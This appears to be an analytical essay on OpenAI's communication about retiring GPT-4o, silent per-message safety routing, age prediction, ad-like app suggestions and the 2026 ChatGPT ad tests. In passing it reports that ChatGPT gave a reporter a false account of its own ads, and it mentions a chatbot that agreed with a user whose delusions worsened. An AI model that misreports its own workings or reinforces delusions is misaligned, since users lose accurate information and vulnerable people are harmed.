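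OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told the newspaper that the company builds ChatGPT to help users thrive, and pays attention to whether they return because that shows it is "useful enough to come back to". The growth goal doesn't contradict this, since OpenAI could add 5% more daily users by improving search or fixing bugs. Popularity also matters for safety, because a safe model can't protect users who dislike it and leave for a worse one.

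But the number doesn't measure whether the engagement is healthy. Suppose 800 people use ChatGPT for tasks and open it every other day on average, while 200 rely on it for company and open it every day. On a typical day, 600 of these 1,000 users open it. If 60 of the task users also start relying on it for company and open it every day, the daily figure rises to 630. That 5% increase would meet OpenAI's target, even though it came entirely from more people depending on a chatbot for company.

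There is no evidence that Turley wanted growth of that kind. But his October message linked a complaint about the safer model to a growth target less than three months away, which fits poorly with what he told Heath in August. He had defended the cost of keeping GPT-4o by saying that decisions driven by short-term metrics usually run a product into the ground.

### GPT-4o's retirement

OpenAI kept working on its models' warmth. In November 2025 it released GPT-5.1, which was "warmer and more conversational", according to the launch text quoted in thezvi's *GPT 5.1 Follows Custom Instructions and Glazes*. Users of GPT-5.1 and its successor, GPT-5.2, could choose a base style such as Friendly and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm.

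On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that feedback from GPT-4o's users had shaped the newer models, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez put that at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The true number was probably several times higher, since the New York Times had reported hundreds of millions of daily users. The percentage also understates GPT-4o's popularity among those who could choose it, because free users had lost the option in August.

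OpenAI gave 15 days' notice before retiring GPT-4o. That kept Turley's promise as he had worded it, because people learned when and how the model would go. It's harder to call 15 days "plenty of notice", as Altman had put it. Platformer had asked for at least several months, and OpenAI had given subscribers three months with GPT-5 after releasing GPT-5.1. In OpenAI's favor, Altman had indicated from the start that GPT-4o's return might be temporary, and people had six months to try the alternatives. But the GPT-5.1 announcement had said that GPT-5's retirement didn't affect other legacy models, which could reasonably have reassured GPT-4o users.

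Turley had also said consumers would get advance notice like the notice business customers got. OpenAI said on its help page that business and education customers could keep GPT-4o inside custom GPTs, their tailored versions of ChatGPT, until April 3, seven weeks longer than ordinary subscribers had.

The second protest was smaller but determined. Users campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* reported that accessibility was among their worries. On a live podcast the week before the retirement, a host told Altman that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. Altman said relationships with chatbots were no longer an abstract concern.

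Users complained that they didn't connect with GPT-5.2, partly because OpenAI had added guardrails that discouraged the kind of relationship they'd had with GPT-4o. A Friendly setting was unlikely to satisfy them, since OpenAI had deliberately removed part of what they missed.

The psychologist Stephanie Johnson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that isolated or neurodivergent people could benefit from practicing social skills with a friendly chatbot, and that some users might grieve for GPT-4o as they would for a friend. Their loss could be real even if the relationship had been bad for them. Some did not accept the loss and used the API to build their own versions of GPT-4o, which would probably lack ChatGPT's break reminders and other safeguards.

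## Explaining changes that users found first: safety routing and apparent ads

Twice in late 2025, Turley posted on X about something users had already found in ChatGPT. In September they noticed that a model they hadn't picked was answering some of their messages, and in December they saw what looked like advertisements.

A company can tell users that it has a policy, that the policy is now in effect, or that it is applying the policy to them right now. A bank might write in its terms that it can hold suspicious payments, announce in March that it has started doing so, and text a customer when it holds their rent payment. Without that text, even a customer who has read the terms will be confused when the landlord says the rent hasn't arrived.

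### Why OpenAI began routing messages

In August 2025 the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI for wrongful death. According to heise online's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics*, the chatbot had allegedly offered to help with a suicide note. *OpenAI to route sensitive conversations to GPT-5, introduce parental controls* describes another case reported around the same time, in which a man's delusions worsened until he killed his mother and himself.

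OpenAI announced its response on September 2, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). It would "soon begin to route some sensitive conversations", such as those showing "signs of acute distress", to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. The switch would happen "regardless of which model a person first selected". In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently and had been harder to manipulate.

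The company also promised parental controls within a month and released them on September 29. Parents could set quiet hours and turn off voice mode, memory or image generation (Bellan, 2025, *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*). If the system detected possible self-harm, a small team would review the case and might alert the parents. Safety routing applied to adults too, and because it arrived within days of the parental controls, many felt OpenAI was treating them like children.

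### Turley's thread

On September 27, a user posted evidence on X that ChatGPT was sending some messages to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. Turley posted his explanation about ten hours later, judging by the timestamps encoded in the two posts' IDs. Willison (2025) preserved most of the thread.

Turley began by acknowledging "the strong reactions to 4o responses" and wrote that OpenAI had started testing a safety routing system. OpenAI had disclosed the policy more than three weeks in advance, but Turley did not confirm that it was live until users had noticed it working.

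He then wrote that, "as we previously mentioned", ChatGPT might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". The Decoder pointed out that this covered more than acute distress. It did go further than the September 2 announcement, but by a little less than critics suggested, because the announcement gave acute distress only as an example of a sensitive conversation. The bigger change was the word "emotional", which could cover conversations about weddings or football. Few readers of the announcement would have expected OpenAI to reroute those.

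The list of replacement models had also grown. The announcement mentioned only reasoning models, but Turley wrote that the system might use "a reasoning model or GPT-5 designed to handle these contexts with extra care". Users had probably found the second of these. OpenAI's published argument for routing relied on the advantages of reasoning models, so it didn't cover this version of GPT-5.

Turley compared safety routing to the way ChatGPT already sent difficult questions to reasoning models. The mechanism is similar, but users who pick GPT-4o, unlike those who leave GPT-5 on Auto, haven't asked ChatGPT to choose a model for them. He also described the change as a temporary switch "from the default model", but GPT-4o hadn't been the default since August, and many of the angriest users had deliberately chosen it. The company's announcement was clearer on this point than his thread.

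Turley added that routing happened "on a per-message basis" and that ChatGPT would say which model was active "when asked". Bellan also quotes him as writing that OpenAI wanted to learn from real use "before a wider rollout".

### One sensitive message in five

With per-message routing, for example, a user could pick GPT-4o and ask for help with a family dinner, and the system might flag only the third message.

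| Message | Model selected | Model that answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Suggest a menu for eight people. | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| 2. Swap the fish for something vegetarian. | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| 3. It's our first dinner since Dad died and I can't stop crying. | GPT-4o | Safety model |
| 4. How long do the potatoes need? | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| 5. Write a short invitation. | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |

The user may notice that the third answer sounds different. If they ask after the fifth message which model is active, ChatGPT could correctly answer "GPT-4o" without revealing the switch. To find out about it, they would have to suspect a switch and ask about the third reply specifically, and Turley didn't promise that ChatGPT could answer that question.

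Since August, users had also been able to check which model had written an answer by hovering over the Regenerate button, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a user reported seeing "GPT-5 used" on answers while the menu still showed GPT-4o. So OpenAI did give users a little notice, but they had to find the label, and it didn't explain why the model had changed.

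### How easily the system switched

The most detailed outside evidence came from a user called Lex. Lex (2025), in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, examined 48 exchanges with ChatGPT along with the technical data that recorded which model had answered. "Distil that last reply for me" went to the GPT-5 model Lex had selected. "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to gpt-5-chat-safety. (Nexus was the user's name for the chatbot.)

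Lex called the evidence "irrefutable", which is too strong for 48 exchanges between one user and one named persona. They can't show how often the system switched for other people, or whether the name or the praise triggered the switch. But if the data are genuine, they show that the system sometimes switched when nobody was in distress.

Mistakes like this are hard to avoid because dangerous situations are rare. Suppose one message in 1,000 comes from someone in danger, and the system catches every such message but wrongly flags 2% of the others. It will then make about 20 false flags for every correct one, so most people who notice the switch won't have needed it. The system could still be worth using, since a stiff reply to a cheerful user does much less harm than a bad reply to a suicidal one.

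### The argument over consent

Paying adults objected that they had chosen a model, hadn't agreed to a substitute and couldn't switch the routing off. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who complained of "silent overrides" and called the model menu "basically UI theater". Another, in *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, asked for a way to lock a chat to GPT-4o. This user had ongoing projects, and a change of model halfway through can spoil a story or a long edit.

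OpenAI had a good reason not to let users turn routing off. People with worsening delusions who like GPT-4o because it agrees with them would be among the most likely to do so.

There is also some evidence that the model a distressed person reaches can make a large difference. On October 3, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, the faster version of GPT-5, with help from more than 170 mental health experts. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the update led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. These figures compare the default model before and after the update, so they don't measure the effect of routing.

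But this argument supports making routing compulsory, and OpenAI could have done that and made it visible too. A message saying that ChatGPT thinks the user is in distress might feel like a rebuke, and some people would stop talking. A plain label with the model's name, visible without hovering, would avoid most of that risk.

Anthropic later introduced similar routing for other risks. When its safety checks flag a request to its Fable 5 models on a topic such as cyberattacks or biology, another model may answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that users see a notice and a label naming the model that answered. Users can turn off automatic switching, but a flagged request then pauses the conversation, so the safeguard still works. OpenAI could have shown a similar notice, but pausing the conversation would be a poor way to treat someone in crisis.

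### Routing and age checks after the thread

The system changed within a week of Turley's thread. From October 3, ChatGPT sent sensitive messages to GPT-5 Instant, which OpenAI said now handled them as well as the reasoning model and answered faster. This applied to people using Auto or a non-reasoning model such as GPT-4o. OpenAI repeated in its *Model Release Notes* that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked". The notes record no visible notice of safety routing, no way to turn it off and no end to it between then and August 2026. The dispute over GPT-4o ended when OpenAI retired the model in February 2026.

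A similar episode in 2026 involving Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, ended better. In February, a subscriber found in its logs that GPT-5.2 was answering in place of GPT-5.3-Codex, and complained in *Ask HN* (2026) that the switch was silent. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that by the end of April, Codex showed a notice when it rerouted a request over suspected cyber misuse, and users could report mistakes. Turley didn't run Codex, but its notice shows that OpenAI could tell users about a safety switch as it happened.

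On January 20, 2026, OpenAI began predicting which ChatGPT accounts belonged to people under 18 and giving those accounts extra protections. Reuters' *OpenAI introduces global age prediction feature on ChatGPT to identify minor accounts* (2026) reported that the feature would reach the European Union within weeks, and that OpenAI was preparing to allow adult content. The system mistakenly put some adults in the teen version. They could leave it by proving their age to Persona, an outside verification company, but TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* (2026) noted that some disliked having to share more personal information to correct OpenAI's error.

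Age checks resolve only part of the complaint about routing. They can keep rules meant for teenagers from being applied to adults, but adults can also be suicidal, so proof of age is a weak reason to exempt someone from a safeguard for people in distress.

### Suggestions that looked like ads

In October 2025, OpenAI began letting other companies offer apps inside ChatGPT, and ChatGPT sometimes suggested these apps without being asked. On December 1, a screenshot spread on X showing a suggestion that read "Find a fitness class" and offered to connect Peloton, the exercise company. Yuchen Jin, a startup founder who paid $200 a month for the Pro plan, wrote that it had appeared while he was discussing a podcast featuring Elon Musk with ChatGPT. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI slammed for app suggestions that looked like ads* reported that an Apple Music subscriber couldn't get ChatGPT to stop recommending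 Spotify.

Daniel McAuley, OpenAI's data lead for ChatGPT, replied on X the same day that the Peloton suggestion was "not an ad (there's no financial component)", but that its irrelevance made for a "bad/confusing experience" (TechSpot, 2025).

Benjamin De Kraker, a former employee of Musk's xAI, also complained, posting a screenshot of an option to shop at Target. According to Engadget's *OpenAI’s head of ChatGPT says posts appearing to show in-app ads*, McAuley again replied that this was an app integration, not an ad.

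Mark Chen, the chief research officer, responded differently on X on December 5. He agreed that OpenAI should be careful with anything that "feels like an ad" and admitted that "we fell short". He wrote that OpenAI had turned off suggestions of this kind while it improved the model's precision, and was looking at controls that would let users reduce or disable them.

Turley posted later that day, according to *OpenAI says it's turned off app suggestions that look like ads* (Ha, 2025). Some copies are dated December 6, probably because of time zones. He wrote that he was seeing "lots of confusion about ads rumors", that there were "no live tests for ads", and that any screenshots were "either not real or not ads". He added that if OpenAI did pursue ads, it would take "a thoughtful approach". He didn't mention that the company had just switched the suggestions off.

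### Was the denial accurate?

Whether Turley's denial was accurate depends partly on the definition of an ad. McAuley used a common one, under which someone has to pay for the placement. No evidence has emerged that Peloton or Target paid for these suggestions, so by that definition the denial was probably accurate.

But businesses also advertise without being paid by anyone else, as when a supermarket puts up a poster for its own bakery. By this broader definition, the suggestions were ads. An unprompted invitation to connect Peloton promoted both companies even if neither paid the other, because OpenAI wanted people to use its new apps and Peloton stood to gain customers.

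Many users cared more about how the suggestions affected them than about whether they counted as ads. One X user quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI walks back ad-like app suggestions in ChatGPT* (2025) argued that the genuine suggestions were eroding trust "because they feel like ads". A person who asks ChatGPT a technical question and gets an offer to shop at Target has to wonder what else in the answer serves somebody's business interests. Chen's post addressed that problem without settling whether the suggestions were ads, while Turley's focused on that definition and blamed confusion for the rest.

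His phrase "not real or not ads" also grouped fabricated screenshots with genuine ones. McAuley had already confirmed that the Peloton suggestion was real. Turley could have written that some of the screenshots showed real app suggestions, that nobody had paid for them, and that OpenAI had turned them off. That would have denied paid advertising just as firmly and been much more useful to someone who had seen a suggestion.

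The denial left out even more about OpenAI's plans. Engadget noted that in November someone had found several references to ads in a test version of ChatGPT's Android app. BestMediaInfo (2025) cited reports that OpenAI was exploring shopping-related placements, and that Altman had declared a "code red" to improve the chatbot and pushed other projects back. All of this is compatible with "no live tests." In Turley's defense, the delay may have left him unsure whether or when ads would launch, and companies rarely announce plans they have just postponed. Still, his phrase "if we do pursue ads" made ads sound more remote than they were.

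### The ad tests of 2026

On January 16, 2026, six weeks after Turley's post, OpenAI announced that it planned to test ads. Fidji Simo, then head of its applications business, wrote the announcement, a company post titled *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). The test began in the United States on February 9, for logged-in adults on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. More expensive plans stayed free of ads, so the test did not include subscribers like Jin.

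Turley's promise of a "thoughtful approach" included no date and no standard for judging it. But the ad launch compares well with both earlier episodes. OpenAI published its principles 24 days before the test and announced the test on the day it began. It labeled each ad as sponsored and placed it apart from the answer. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), users could also find out why they were seeing an ad, dismiss it, or turn off personalization. Free users could opt out of ads if they accepted fewer daily messages.

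These labels matter because ChatGPT doesn't reliably describe its own advertising. AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were* reports that when a reporter asked ChatGPT why no ads were appearing, it said they ran only on mobile, which an OpenAI spokesperson said was untrue. Turley's routing thread had suggested that users ask ChatGPT which model is in use. It may answer that question more accurately, but its mistake about ads is a reason not to rely on the answer.

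AdExchanger also listed Target, which had appeared in the earlier screenshots, among the first advertisers. This doesn't show that Target had paid for anything in December.

On March 26, about six weeks into the test, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said it would expand the test to Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It didn't say what those metrics were. By August 11 it had also launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

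Some critics thought labels weren't enough. A researcher who resigned from OpenAI after the announcement argued that people tell ChatGPT about medical fears and religious doubts, and that advertising built on such conversations could manipulate them in ways nobody yet understands. In a January 22 letter to Altman, US senator Edward Markey (2026) noted that the plan came "just a few weeks" after OpenAI had denied testing ads. He acknowledged that it included important safeguards, such as keeping ads away from conversations about health, mental health or politics, but asked whether OpenAI would use those conversations to choose ads people saw later. When the test began, OpenAI wrote that it matched ads partly to users' past chats, but did not say in its launch post whether it excluded sensitive ones.
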